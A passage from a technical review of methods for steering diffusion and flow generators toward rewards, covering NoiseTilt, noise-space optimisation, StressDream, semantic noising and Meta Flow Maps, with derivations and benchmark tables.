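Whitening moves the gradient, in several rounds, to a nearby vector whose statistics fall within ranges that typical noise rarely leaves. Hwang and colleagues compute these ranges in advance at a confidence level of 99.99%. The main operation has five steps:

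1. Cut the vector into small blocks, for example of four numbers.
2. Sort the numbers within each block.
3. Sort the smallest numbers of all the blocks among themselves, then the second-smallest numbers, and so on.
4. Clip each entry to the range expected at its place in this double ordering.
5. Undo both sorts, so that every number returns to its original position.

For example, if 65,536 Gaussian numbers are sorted in increasing order and cut into pairs, their overall distribution is still Gaussian, but the two numbers in each pair are almost equal. In the middle pair, both are about 0. In real noise, the smaller numbers of the pairs have a median of −0.545, with an allowed range of about −0.57 to −0.52, so clipping moves the middle pair to about −0.52 and 0.52. Testing only the overall distribution would have left the pair unchanged.

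Some blocks can still have an unusually high or low average, so whitening also adjusts the mean and spread of each block. It then transforms the vector and repeats the procedure. A Fourier transform reveals periodic patterns, and repeated sums and differences of neighbouring numbers reveal other large-scale structure. These transforms turn Gaussian noise into Gaussian noise, so the same ranges apply. Noise that is already Gaussian passes through the whole procedure almost unchanged. On FLUX, whitening adds 0.07 seconds to a guided step of 0.87 seconds.

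### Results on images and video

The main test used 45 animal prompts and steered FLUX with a learned predictor of an image's attractiveness to people. Every run had 25 steps. Methods that follow a single sample could also use best-of-20, which gave them the same 500 function evaluations as the search methods. VQA Score, one of the four held-out rewards, measures how well an image matches its prompt.

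| Method | Evaluations | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | VQA Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25 | 6.03 | 0.2144 | 0.2759 | 1.05 | 0.964 |
| Best-of-20 | 500 | 6.73 | 0.2197 | 0.2890 | 1.14 | 0.960 |
| DPS with best-of-20 | 500 | 6.76 | 0.2191 | 0.2861 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| SVDD | 500 | 7.14 | 0.2177 | 0.2814 | 1.03 | 0.951 |
| NoiseTilt | 25 | 7.45 | 0.2200 | 0.2928 | 1.26 | 0.973 |
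| NoiseTilt with best-of-20 | 500 | 7.97 | 0.2197 | 0.2932 | 1.17 | 0.961 |

A single NoiseTilt run beat every competing method on the steering reward, including SVDD, which selects among candidate steps. It also had better held-out scores than the base model. On a second image model, Z-Image, a single run reached 7.35, while the best competing method reached 6.24 with 500 evaluations.

NoiseTilt's held-out results were weaker when PickScore steered the images. On 100 complex prompts, a single NoiseTilt run scored 0.2224 on PickScore, slightly above SVDD's 0.2204. But SVDD was better on three of the four held-out rewards, with an ImageReward of 0.76 against 0.53. Best-of-20 raised NoiseTilt's ImageReward to 0.74, still below SVDD's, and its VQA Score of 0.802 was also below SVDD's 0.820.

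A counting test gives clearer evidence that NoiseTilt partly exploits the steering reward. Forty prompts each asked for a given number of objects. One counting network steered the images and a second checked them. With 1000 evaluations, NoiseTilt reduced the error measured by the steering network from 16.4 to 0.045, but by the second network's count, the images were still off by 2.3 objects on average. That was still the best result of any method, compared with 3.1 for SVDD. NoiseTilt produced exactly the right number of objects for 15 of the 40 prompts, compared with 12 for the best rivals.

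For video, Hwang and colleagues steered the model Wan2.1 with VideoReward, a learned score for motion, visual quality and agreement with the prompt. The base model scored −0.399, DPS −0.130 and NoiseTilt 3.465. Held-out measures of smoothness, image quality and consistency hardly changed with NoiseTilt. Aesthetic quality, for example, was 0.610 for the base model and 0.612 for NoiseTilt, while DPS lowered it to 0.587. NoiseTilt therefore avoided the loss of quality seen with DPS, but the held-out measures do not confirm an improvement nearly as large as the one in VideoReward.

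The count of function evaluations understates NoiseTilt's computation because it includes only forward runs of the diffusion model. Each NoiseTilt step also needs the same backward pass as DPS, while SVDD and best-of-N need none. A backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward one, so 25 guided steps take roughly as much as 75 ordinary ones. On that estimate, NoiseTilt uses about one-seventh of the computation that SVDD does, rather than one-twentieth.

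### The mean still moves

The mean would stay in place if w were fresh random noise. But once the sampler has reached x_t, the gradient has a definite value, and so has w. Only ε is still random, so the next state has

- mean μ + σ_t√ρ · w
- variance σ_t²(1 − ρ)

NoiseTilt therefore also shifts the mean, while reducing the noise. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their step does not exactly match the model's own, and they calculate how far it moves the sample, on average, along the reward gradient.

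The size and shape of the shift are different. With ρ = 0.3, the value used for these image tests, the shift is about 0.55σ_t per coordinate, and the standard deviation of the remaining noise falls to 0.84σ_t. The squared length of the whole perturbation is then about (0.3N + 0.7N)σ_t² = Nσ_t², the same as for ordinary noise. Adding the same shift without reducing the noise would give 1.3Nσ_t². On FLUX, the perturbation's length would then be 292σ_t instead of 256σ_t, about fifty standard deviations above the typical length.

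In the direction of the reward gradient, however, the perturbation is far larger than ordinary noise. Hwang and colleagues give an example in which w has a cosine similarity of ρ = 0.1 with the gradient. Its component in that direction is then 0.1 · 256 = 25.6, and multiplying by √0.3 gives about 14. Ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, so a displacement of 14 would essentially never occur by chance. By their rough formula, even ρ = 0.1 has the effect of choosing the best of more than 10¹⁴ random candidates at every step.

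The KL divergence also shows a large departure. For a w of length √N, the divergence of one NoiseTilt step from the model's own step is

−(N/2) · ln(1 − ρ)

With N = 65,536 and ρ = 0.3, this is about 11,700. Shifting the mean by the same vector and leaving the noise at full strength gives ρN/2, or about 9,800, so NoiseTilt moves further from the model's step by this measure. SVDD with 20 candidates can add at most 2.05 per step. These numbers are upper limits on what each step adds to the divergence of the finished images. The actual amount may be much smaller, since many noise patterns can lead to similar images.

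The images were still good, which suggests that a diffusion model can work with very large shifts if they look like noise. A comparison of whitening methods supports this. When Hwang and colleagues only rescaled the gradient to the right length, the aesthetic score rose to 7.10, but ImageReward fell to 0.89, below the base model's 1.05. Full whitening gave an aesthetic score of 7.45 and an ImageReward of 1.26. Using the raw gradient in place of w gave an aesthetic score of only 6.24, but ImageReward (1.29) and HPSv2 were both higher than with full whitening. Part of the improvement in held-out rewards therefore seems to come from something other than following the aesthetic reward.

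The experiments do not show that the gradient has to enter through the noise. Testing this would require a comparison with a sampler that adds the whitened gradient to the mean and keeps the noise at full strength. The published tests also vary ρ without varying the guidance scale of DPS. In the aesthetic test, DPS with best-of-20 scored only 0.03 higher than best-of-20 alone, so the DPS guidance may have been too weak.

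### Distance from the reward-tilted distribution

Exact guidance shifts the mean by σ_t² · ∇ log h_t, where h_t is the noisy likelihood. The size of this shift depends on how strongly the expected reward changes with the current state. Whitening removes most of this dependence, because w always has a length of about √N. Doubling every reward would therefore barely change a NoiseTilt step, although it would change the reward-tilted distribution as much as halving β. A nearly flat reward also produces almost as long a shift as a steep one. Users choose ρ by experiment, and no formula connects it to β.

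NoiseTilt's total shift also depends on the number of steps. With four times as many steps, the noise σ_t in each step is about half as large. Exact shifts are proportional to σ_t², so each becomes about a quarter as large and their total stays about the same. NoiseTilt's shifts are proportional to σ_t, so each becomes only about half as large, and their total about doubles if w keeps pointing in a similar direction.

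The FLUX results fit this calculation. With 100 steps instead of 25, the aesthetic score of a single run rose from 7.45 to 8.05, while ImageReward fell from 1.26 to 1.15 and HPSv2 from 0.293 to 0.285. Raising ρ had a similar effect. At ρ = 1, where no fresh noise remains, the aesthetic score was 7.76 and ImageReward only 0.96. So NoiseTilt is better described as a search for high rewards than as a way to sample from the tilted distribution.

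### Optimising the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise z is the only random input, so the finished output is a function g(z). Changing z can therefore steer the output without altering the sampler's steps. The reward is evaluated directly on g(z) instead of a denoised estimate, but each evaluation takes a complete run of the sampler.

Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, use an exact relation between the two spaces. Suppose one draws the starting noise from a distribution proportional to

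(Gaussian density of z) · exp(r(g(z))/β)

The outputs g(z) then follow the reward-tilted distribution, because all starting points that lead to the same output x receive the same factor, exp(r(x)/β). The total probability of x therefore changes by that factor. The noisy likelihood is no longer needed. The remaining difficulty is drawing starting noise from this new distribution.

Most methods instead search for a single good noise vector by gradient ascent on the reward. Direct noise optimisation, introduced by Zhiwei Tang and colleagues, adjusts all the noise used in a run, including any added during sampling. It normally requires a differentiable reward, but can also estimate the gradient from reward values. Each update requires a complete run. In a test by Hwang and colleagues, 20 updates of 25 steps each raised the aesthetic score on FLUX to 6.77, compared with 7.97 for NoiseTilt with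 the same 500 evaluations. The HPSv2 score fell slightly below the base model's.

*Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents RTS, a method that needs only the reward's value, not its gradient. RTS makes several random changes to a noise vector without changing its length, and compares the rewards of the results. It combines the changes into an estimate of the direction that increases the reward, giving more weight to those that raised it most, and biases the next changes toward that direction. Because this direction is a sum of random vectors, it should look like noise without whitening. For random samplers, RTS also adjusts the noise at a few later steps where the sampling path bends most sharply. Dai and colleagues report that the GenEval score rose by 20.7% on Stable Diffusion 3 and by 15.6% on FLUX.

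### StressDream and plausible accidents

In StressDream, Seo and colleagues optimise the starting noise of video world models to find out what could go wrong when a robot acts. These models predict what the robot's cameras would show after a given series of actions. A few random predictions may all show success even if an accident is quite possible, so StressDream searches for a prediction in which a specified event occurs, such as coffee beans spilling from a bag.

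StressDream prompts a vision-language model with the video and a question about whether the event occurs. The reward is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Users can therefore describe a new event in words without training a reward model, but they need access to the vision-language model's gradients. To keep the noise typical, the objective also penalizes a wrong length, correlations between coordinates and an uneven distribution of power across spatial frequencies. Whitening enforces similar properties by projection.

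Computing the exact gradient would require a backward pass through 50 denoising steps. This takes too much memory for the driving model, whose noise has 921,600 coordinates. StressDream therefore computes the gradient with respect to the finished video, multiplies it by a constant, and applies it directly to the starting noise. This shortcut assumes that changing one coordinate of the noise mainly changes the same coordinate of the output. It raised the reward in practice, including on a smaller robot-arm model where the exact gradient was feasible but did not raise the reward. Seo and colleagues suspect that the exact gradient vanished or lost numerical precision over the many steps.

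They used a small simulation of a car whose steering reversed at random 20% of the time to check whether the predicted accidents were really possible. StressDream found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms, whereas guidance during denoising predicted many impossible failures. On a measure of how far the generated images lay from the training data, unsteered predictions scored 167, StressDream 172 and guidance 195. StressDream scored 697 without the penalties on the noise. The results for guidance agree with the concern of Hwang and colleagues about guided states, although the guidance in this test used a simplified gradient that bypassed the denoising network.

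On real robot tasks, StressDream raised the share of failures detected from 54% to 94%. Seo and colleagues then retrained a robot's control model, giving less weight to demonstrations that StressDream predicted could have failed, and the robot's success rate rose from 39% to 71%. The method is still limited by the prior, so a driving model trained without collision videos could not be steered into predicting collisions. StressDream is also slow, taking about 30 minutes for 20 updates on the driving model, where a single prediction takes one to two minutes.

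### Learning a distribution of starting noise

Repeating a search for every output is especially wasteful with few-step generators, which run a network only one to five times per output in these tests. Shin and colleagues instead train a small flow model to turn Gaussian noise into noise that leads to high rewards, and leave the generator unchanged.

During training, Noise Policy Optimization draws a batch of starting noise samples, generates an output from each and compares each output's reward with the batch average. It then makes noise with above-average rewards more likely and other noise less likely. A penalty keeps the learned distribution close to the original Gaussian. The method needs only reward values, so it also works for text and for scores that have no usable gradient.

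| Task and reward | Unsteered | Learned noise | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: aesthetic score | 6.09 | 6.46 in 0.15 s | 6.57 in 2.51 s (N = 32) |
| Text: probability of the requested topic | 0.14 | 0.94 in 0.07 s | 0.96 in 5.87 s (N = 64) |
| Proteins: mixture of structural elements | −0.85 | 0.81 in 0.15 s | −0.29 in 17.71 s (N = 256) |

On images and text, the learned noise came close to best-of-N in a small fraction of the time. On proteins it did much better than best-of-N, probably because the wanted structures were rare even among 256 samples. Fine-tuning the protein generator directly with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, left no designable structures, while the learned noise kept a much larger share designable.

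The trained sampler is approximate, even though the relation between noise and outputs is exact. The flow model only approximates the required noise distribution, and its training relies on approximate likelihoods and an approximate penalty. Generation also takes 2.2 to 2.6 times as long as without steering. The flow model is specific to one generator and one reward, so changing either requires new training.

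## Semantic noising, which supports a family of rewards at no extra sampling cost

Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, train a generator once and can then steer it with any reward from a large family, at any strength. A steered output takes as many runs of the network as an unsteered one. Each reward must be a simple function of a list of features, which a fixed function φ computes from a finished output x. For images, φ can be CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content.

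### Noisy features as a reward

Suppose that someone computes φ(x) for an output x, adds Gaussian noise of variance 1/γ to each feature and reveals only the result, v. By Bayes' rule, the outputs that could have led to v have the distribution

p(x | v) ∝ p(x) · exp(−(γ/2) · ‖v − φ(x)‖²)

Expanding the square gives a term in ‖v‖², which does not depend on x and drops out. With a = γv, the rest is

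p(x | v) ∝ p(x) · exp(a·φ(x) − (γ/2) · ‖φ(x)‖²)

This is the reward-tilted distribution for β = 1 and the reward r(x) = a·φ(x) − (γ/2)‖φ(x)‖². A model that has learned to generate outputs from noisy features can therefore sample from a tilted distribution. The features need not come from a real output, so a user can choose a and γ freely. Doubling both doubles the reward, which has the same effect as halving β.

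Two kinds of reward from this family are especially useful. Setting a = λz* and γ = λ gives the reward −(λ/2)‖φ(x) − z*‖², up to a constant, which favours outputs with features close to a reference z*. Setting γ = 0 makes the reward a weighted sum of the features, which can predict a property such as aesthetic quality. The sum of two such rewards has the same form, so a user can steer by several properties at once.

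The developer has to choose the features before training, although the user chooses the reward afterwards. The features strongly affect the samples a reward produces. When Karczewski and colleagues used pixels as features, a reward for closeness to a reference photograph pulled the samples towards that exact photograph. With CLIP features, the same kind of reward produced varied images with similar content.

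### The shifted-input identity

A diffusion model that generates the features itself can apply these rewards without any training on noisy features as an extra input. The derivation is simplest when the features are the output itself, φ(x) = x, and noising adds Gaussian noise of variance s. (If noising also shrinks the clean data, one first divides the noisy state by the same factor.) Define the rescaled coordinates

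τ = 1/s and x̃ = x_t/s

The precision τ is close to 0 for almost pure noise and grows without limit as the sample becomes clean. Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, showed that the possible completions of a noisy state have a simple form in these coordinates:

p(x | x̃, τ) ∝ p(x) · exp(x̃·x − (τ/2) · ‖x‖²)

This is the formula for noisy features again, with x̃ in place of a and τ in place of γ. Multiplying it by exp(a·x − (γ/2)‖x‖²) only changes the two coefficients, to x̃ + a and τ + γ. If D(x̃, τ) is the model's denoised estimate, the denoised estimate for the tilted distribution is therefore

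D_r(x̃, τ) = D(x̃ + a, τ + γ)

At each step, the sampler runs the original network on the shifted input and uses the result to update the unshifted state. By Tweedie's identity, the denoised estimate determines the score, so the guidance is exact if the network is perfect. This method requires no network for the noisy likelihood and no backward pass.

The result makes sense if we treat the noisy state and the reward as two measurements of the finished output. Two independent Gaussian measurements of the same quantity combine into one whose precision is the sum of theirs. *GLASS Flows* (Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this to draw varied completions of a half-finished sample with a deterministic sampler.

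The prior N(0, 1) provides a check. Completing the square shows that the denoised estimate is D(x̃, τ) = x̃/(1 + τ). The tilted distribution is Gaussian with mean a/(1 + γ) and precision 1 + γ. Combining it with a noisy state of precision τ gives the mean

(x̃ + a)/(1 + τ + γ)

which is D at the shifted input, as the identity requires.

The earlier measurement example for diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) had a measured value of y = 1 and an error variance of 0.1, so a = 10 and γ = 10. At x_t = 0 and a noise variance of 1, the shifted input is (10, 11). The denoised estimate is then 10/12, or about 0.83, which agrees with the exact gradient given in that example.

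*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) proved the identity for linear rewards. *Technical Note on Relating Scores of Tilted Distributions* (McDonald, 2026) added the quadratic term, which lowers the noise level at which the network runs. This term must have the same strength in every direction, as the noise does. Quadratic rewards without this symmetry can be much harder to handle. The identity is also useful in training. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (Yesiltepe, Berner and colleagues, 2026) trained four-step versions of large image models to match the original model's estimates at many shifted inputs, because these estimates together determine the full distribution of completions.

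### Inputs that the network has not seen

A trained network is accurate only on inputs like those in its training data, and shifted inputs can be very different. For a linear reward, the shift moves x_t by s·a, where s is the variance of the noise in x_t. When s = 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, but a coordinate with a = 1 moves by 100, or ten standard deviations. The problem is worst at the start of sampling, when the noise is strongest.

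Features of constant length avoid this problem. If ‖φ(x)‖ is the same for every output, the quadratic term is constant and every γ gives the same tilted distribution. In practice γ still matters, because the network makes different errors at different inputs. Karczewski and colleagues scale their CLIP embeddings to length 1 and use a small positive γ, which limits the shift. They chose γ = 0.01 by looking at samples. Values between 0.03 and 0.1 followed the exact tilt of the embeddings more closely, but the images showed the requested class less often.

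McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, change the training instead. They work with data whose coordinates are −1 or +1, add the reward as one more coordinate, and rescale the coordinates at random before adding noise. The network therefore also trains on inputs with an unusually large reward coordinate, as occurs under a strong tilt. In a test on 9×9 Sudoku, only 5% of the 10 million training grids were valid, but with strong tilts the better of two samplers produced valid grids almost 90% of the time. The network's own reward coordinate overestimated the rate of valid grids by 8 to 12 percentage points. This method is also somewhat less flexible, since a reward has to be part of the training data.

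### A molecule generator

MolGPT writes a molecule as a string, one character at a time. Because it is not a diffusion model, Karczewski and colleagues trained it to use noisy features directly. They used another network, CLAMP, to turn each training molecule into 768 features, added a random amount of noise to these features, and gave the result to MolGPT as an extra input. Training was otherwise unchanged.

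They then fitted linear predictors of six properties, including molecular weight and the number of rings, without changing the generator. To steer by a property, they multiplied its predictor's weights by the desired strength and supplied the resulting vector in place of noisy features. The average of each property rose or fell steadily with the strength. The same generator could shift two properties at once, each in a chosen direction. For comparison, they trained three versions of MolGPT, each of which received the value of one property as an input. These versions diverged further from the base model to reach the same average.

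However, the steered generator moved only about halfway to the exact tilt. At weak and moderate strengths, the predicted property changed by 50% to 54% of the amount it should have. The generator's KL divergence from the exact tilt was still 51% to 56% of the unsteered model's. This may be partly because the steering vectors were unlike the inputs used in training. The noisy features in training had a cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.7 with the embedding of a real molecule, while the steering vectors were almost at right angles to every training embedding.

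Best-of-N had a better trade-off between the predicted property and divergence except at the weakest strengths, but it took far more computation. To match the steered generator's change in the property, it typically needed 8 samples per molecule at a strength of 2 and 58 at a strength of 5.

### The error from an approximate reward

Even a perfect generator would tilt by the predicted property, not the property itself. Karczewski and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting error. Let π be the distribution tilted by the true reward r, and π̂ the one tilted by its approximation r̂. From the definition of π,

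KL(p ‖ π) = log E_p[exp(r)] − E_p[r]

If r is Gaussian under the prior, the first term is the mean of r plus half its variance, so the divergence is Var(r)/2. The distribution π is also what one gets by tilting π̂ by the error r − r̂. When r and r̂ are jointly Gaussian, tilting by r̂ shifts the average of this error but leaves its variance unchanged. The same calculation then gives KL(π̂ ‖ π) = Var(r − r̂)/2, and dividing the two results gives

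KL(π̂ ‖ π) = (1 − R²) · KL(p ‖ π)

Here R² = 1 − Var(r − r̂)/Var(r) is the share of the reward's variance that the predictor explains. A predictor that explains none of the variance (R² = 0) leaves the divergence unchanged, and a perfect predictor (R² = 1) reduces it to zero.

The predictors of polar surface area, solubility in fat and difficulty of synthesis had R² values of 0.75 to 0.80. By the formula, tilting by the predicted property leaves 20% to 25% of the divergence without steering. This fraction is the same at every reward strength, but the divergence grows with the square of the strength. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is 0.5 without steering and 0.125 with a predictor whose R² is 0.75. For a reward four times as strong, the values are 8 and 2.

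Real properties are only roughly Gaussian. The general formula uses the variance of the prediction error under partly tilted distributions instead of its variance under the prior. A strong tilt therefore requires a predictor that works well on unusual outputs, which may have been rare in its training data. Using the measured properties themselves as features would remove the prediction error, but when Karczewski and colleagues trained a model this way, its trade-off between property and divergence was no better.

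### Four steering methods on one image model

For images, Karczewski and colleagues trained a diffusion model that generates an ImageNet picture together with its CLIP embedding. Steering shifts only the embedding's inputs, and the picture changes to match because the model has learned which pictures and embeddings belong together. The shift raises the precision of the embedding but not of the picture, so the network has to handle a different noise level for each. The team therefore drew the two levels independently during training.

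The added embedding increased the computation for each network run by less than 1%. After 2.4 million training steps, the model had an FID of 2.32, slightly worse than the 2.2 of REG, a comparable model without the CLIP embedding. Both figures are for sampling without classifier-free guidance. *Representation Entanglement for Generation* (2025) reports an FID of about 1.4 for REG with classifier-free guidance.

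The steering reward was the LAION aesthetic score, which estimates how attractive people would find an image. The score is a weighted sum of the features in a normalised CLIP embedding, so it belongs to the family without approximation. At a strength of 1, increasing the score by one standard deviation multiplies an output's relative probability by e.

Every method in the comparison steered the same joint model and produced 1,536 images from 24 classes. MUSIQ and NIMA are aesthetic scores that no method used for steering. Precision here compares each image only with real images of the same class. Feynman–Kac steering (FKS) used 16 particles and scored either the decoded denoised image or the denoised CLIP embedding.

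| Method | LAION score | MUSIQ | NIMA | Precision | GPU-seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.71 | 4.18 | 4.38 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-16 | 5.41 | 4.63 | 4.93 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| DPS, strength 3.5 | 5.47 | 4.36 | 4.69 | 0.56 | 3.8 |
| FKS on the image, strength 0.5 | 5.34 | 4.56 | 4.84 | 0.64 | 5.4 |
| FKS on the embedding, strength 1 | 5.46 | 4.66 | 4.97 | 0.60 | 4.8 |
| Semantic noising, strength 3.5 | 5.37 | 4.73 | 5.09 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
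| DPS, strength 5 | 5.83 | 4.41 | 4.81 | 0.51 | 3.8 |
| FKS on the embedding, strength 10 | 5.79 | 4.92 | 5.30 | 0.58 | 4.8 |
| Semantic noising, strength 12 | 5.81 | 5.09 | 5.64 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

At a strength of 3.5, semantic noising matched best-of-16 in aesthetic score and precision with one-sixteenth of the GPU time. DPS reached a similar precision but took 12 times as long as semantic noising because of its backward passes. Feynman–Kac steering took 15 to 17 times as long but kept a higher precision than semantic noising, most clearly under strong tilts (0.58 versus 0.51).

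Semantic noising had the highest MUSIQ and NIMA scores at both levels, which suggests that it did more than exploit the LAION predictor. These held-out scores are not fully independent evidence, because all three predictors learned from the same collection of human ratings. The choice of reward also favoured semantic noising, because the reward has a simple relation to CLIP features. Best-of-N and Feynman–Kac steering can also use rewards without that relation, and they don't require a specially trained model.

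The joint model also improved Feynman–Kac steering. The reward of the denoised image again predicts the final reward poorly early in sampling. But the LAION score is linear in the embedding, so the score of the denoised embedding is exactly the average score of the possible embeddings. Scoring the denoised embedding gave the best results of the Feynman–Kac versions tested, without extra runs of the diffusion model.

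Karczewski and colleagues checked how close semantic noising came to its target by generating 1,024 unsteered samples per class and reweighting them by the reward to estimate that target. Up to a strength of 3.5, the steered images matched the estimate in both aesthetic score and precision. At higher strengths, too few samples had appreciable weight for the estimate to be reliable.

Strong tilts made the images less realistic. At a strength of 10, the average aesthetic score of the generated embeddings was about nine standard deviations above that of unsteered samples from the same class. The pictures no longer followed the embeddings closely, and the cosine similarity between the generated embedding and CLIP's embedding of the finished picture fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Self-recurrence, the repeated noising and denoising used in universal guidance, can recover some realism. Taking every step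 twice raised the precision of unsteered images from 0.62 to 0.71 and also helped steered ones. This doubled the sampling time, which was still about one-thirteenth that of universal guidance.

*REPA-G* (Sereyjol-Garros, Kirby and colleagues, 2026) also steers by image features, using existing models that learned during training to predict the features of an image-recognition network. At every step, it follows the gradient of the similarity between the predicted features and those of a reference image. This requires a backward pass, which semantic noising avoids. But REPA-G can match the features of individual patches, for example to keep an animal's shape while changing its background, whereas a single CLIP embedding describes the whole picture.

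### Existing models with noisy features

Some published image generators support these tilts without retraining. Stable unCLIP, a version of Stable Diffusion, takes a noisy CLIP embedding as input, which its developers use to produce variations of a picture. Karczewski and colleagues gave it the embedding of Klimt's *The Kiss* and a prompt for a lighthouse, and at high strength the couple from the painting replaced the lighthouse. When they instead used the average embedding of eight Klimt paintings, rescaled to a typical length, the image had Klimt's style and still showed the lighthouse.

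Kandinsky 2.2 generates images in two stages. A diffusion model turns the prompt into a CLIP embedding, and a separate decoder turns the embedding into a picture. A reward on the embedding affects only the diffusion model, so Karczewski and colleagues shifted only that model's inputs. They tested this on 144 pairs of a prompt and a painting, aiming to show the prompt's scene in the painting's style.

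The usual way to combine a prompt with a painting is to generate an embedding from the prompt and mix it with the painting's embedding. Many of the mixed embeddings were shorter or longer than any the model produced by itself. At most 7% of the tilted embeddings fell outside that range of lengths, as expected from a method that stays close to the prior.

The pictures were nevertheless worse. An image counted as a success if two other networks matched it to the right one of 12 prompts and the right one of 12 paintings. At its best strength, tilting succeeded for 48% of the images, compared with 89% for simple mixing. Tilting did worse because its images tended to show either the scene or the painting, not both. The strength was also hard to adjust. For one picture of a fox, the embedding hardly changed until γ reached 0.045, but by 0.05 it had moved about halfway to the painting.

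## Predicting how a half-finished sample will turn out

Semantic noising limits users to rewards built from features that the developer chose before training. A model that can quickly produce many possible finished outputs from a noisy state removes this limit, because any reward can then score those outputs. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues trained such a model in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026). Given a noisy image, it produces a possible finished image in one run of the network, and running it again with new random noise gives a different one.

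### Estimating the noisy likelihood from previews

A Monte Carlo estimate of the noisy likelihood averages exp(r/β) over a few random completions. If exp(r/β) is 1, 1, 1 and 20 for four completions, the estimate is 5.75, and the last completion contributes 87% of it.

If exactly one completion in four is good, 5.75 is also the correct value. But four random previews include no good completion 32% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1, and two or more 26% of the time, which gives at least 10.5. Guidance uses the logarithm of the estimate, which averages 1.37 instead of the correct 1.75. The estimate is less reliable when good completions are rarer. If one completion in a hundred has an exponentiated reward of 2000 and the rest have 1, the correct average is about 21, but four previews include no good completion 96% of the time.

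Potaptchik and colleagues describe two ways to turn previews into a guiding gradient. The first keeps each preview's random noise fixed and computes how its reward would change with the noisy state x_t:

∇ log h_t(x_t) ≈ Σ wᵢ · ∇r(x₀⁽ⁱ⁾)/β, where wᵢ = exp(r(x₀⁽ⁱ⁾)/β) / Σⱼ exp(r(x₀⁽ʲ⁾)/β)

This requires a differentiable reward and a backward pass through the one-step model. The second way needs only the reward's values. Applying Tweedie's identity to both the prior and the tilted distribution, with noise of variance s, gives

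∇ log h_t(x_t) ≈ (Σ wᵢ · x₀⁽ⁱ⁾ − x̂₀) / s

so the sample moves from the denoised estimate x̂₀ towards the weighted average of the previews. Both estimates become exact as the number of previews grows, provided that the previews have the right distribution.

### Training without a reward

Finishing every preview with the ordinary sampler would take 8,000 inner runs for one steered image with 32 previews at each of 250 steps. Flow maps, which are networks that jump to the end of a deterministic sampler's path in one step, are much faster but give only one output for each noisy state.

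A Meta Flow Map takes fresh noise as an extra input. Each noisy state has a deterministic flow that turns pure noise into possible completions of that state, and a single network learns to jump along all of these flows.

Developers can train the network from data by adding noise to a clean example twice, independently. One noisy copy serves as the half-finished sample, and the other is a point on the path from pure noise to a completion. The network takes both as input and learns the velocity that leads to the clean example. Many clean examples could have produced the first copy, and the one used is a random choice among them, so the network learns their whole distribution. A second loss makes one long jump agree with several short ones. Developers can also train the network from an existing flow model, using the formula from *GLASS Flows* to compute the velocities. Neither method uses a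 reward.

For ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, Potaptchik and colleagues started from an existing flow map and trained it for 28 more passes through the data. The original flow model had taken 800 passes and the flow map another 80. Learning to produce varied completions made the images slightly worse, raising the FID from 2.16 to 3.72 with one step and from 1.51 to 1.97 with four.

### Steering tests

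One test of sampling accuracy used handwritten digits and a reward under which 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 should appear in the proportions 1:1:2:2:4. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) produced far too many of the most common digit, while the Meta Flow Map came closer to the right proportions as the number of previews grew.

The main ImageNet test steered images of one class, "tabby cat", towards the prompt "A high-quality, high-resolution photograph of a tabby cat". ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, three learned models of human preferences, served as rewards in separate runs. Every method used the same base model with 250 steps, and each average covers 128 images.

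With only one preview per step, the gradient-based method achieved higher rewards than best-of-1000 on all three. It took 1,250 function evaluations per image, against 251,000 for best-of-1000. This total includes reward evaluations and counts each operation that needs a backward pass twice. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes would raise the method's total to 1,750, still less than a hundredth of the total for best-of-1000. Using more previews, up to 32 per step at 32,250 evaluations, raised the rewards further. The method also outperformed DPS with a similar amount of computation.

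Steering with one reward did not lower the other two. Images steered with HPSv2 had higher PickScores than best-of-1000, and images steered with PickScore had higher HPSv2 scores than best-of-1000. This is good evidence that steering does not simply exploit the reward, although all three rewards are designed to predict human preferences and may share weaknesses.

The advantage of using a single preview over DPS probably comes from scoring a sharp image instead of a blurred average. It can't come from averaging over completions, since a single preview estimates the gradient of the expected reward, not of the soft value.

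These images do not follow a particular reward-tilted distribution either. The guiding gradients were often much larger than the model's velocity, so Potaptchik and colleagues rescaled them at every step to match its length. After rescaling, β affects only the relative weights of the previews, and with one preview it has no effect. A theorem bounds the error of the random sampler without this rescaling by a constant times (1/K + 1/N), for K steps and N previews. But the constant grows exponentially with the dimension, so the bound is weak for images.

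### Diamond Maps

Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026) independently developed the same idea in *Diamond Maps*. Their Posterior Diamond Map is also a one-step model of the completions, trained on velocities from *GLASS Flows*. They found that stopping its jump early gives an ordinary random sampling step of any size in one run, which helps methods that select among particles.

Their second design, the Weighted Diamond Map, uses an existing flow map without further training. It adds some noise to the current state, jumps to a finished output, and repeats this with different noise to get varied previews. These previews do not have the same distribution as the true completions. The weights therefore include a term that favours previews from which noising could plausibly have produced the current state,

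−‖x_t − √a_t · x₀‖² / (2(1 − a_t))

and further corrections based on the score. With all these terms, the gradient estimate becomes exact as the number of previews grows.

The image experiments left the corrections out of the weights because, at high resolution, they overwhelmed the reward. Holderrieth and colleagues kept them in the gradient but rescaled each term to the same length, so the guarantee does not apply to the results. They steered with a sum of four preference and text-matching scores and evaluated the images with GenEval:

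| Model | Method | GenEval | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | unsteered | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| SANA-Sprint | best-of-N | 0.79 | 15 |
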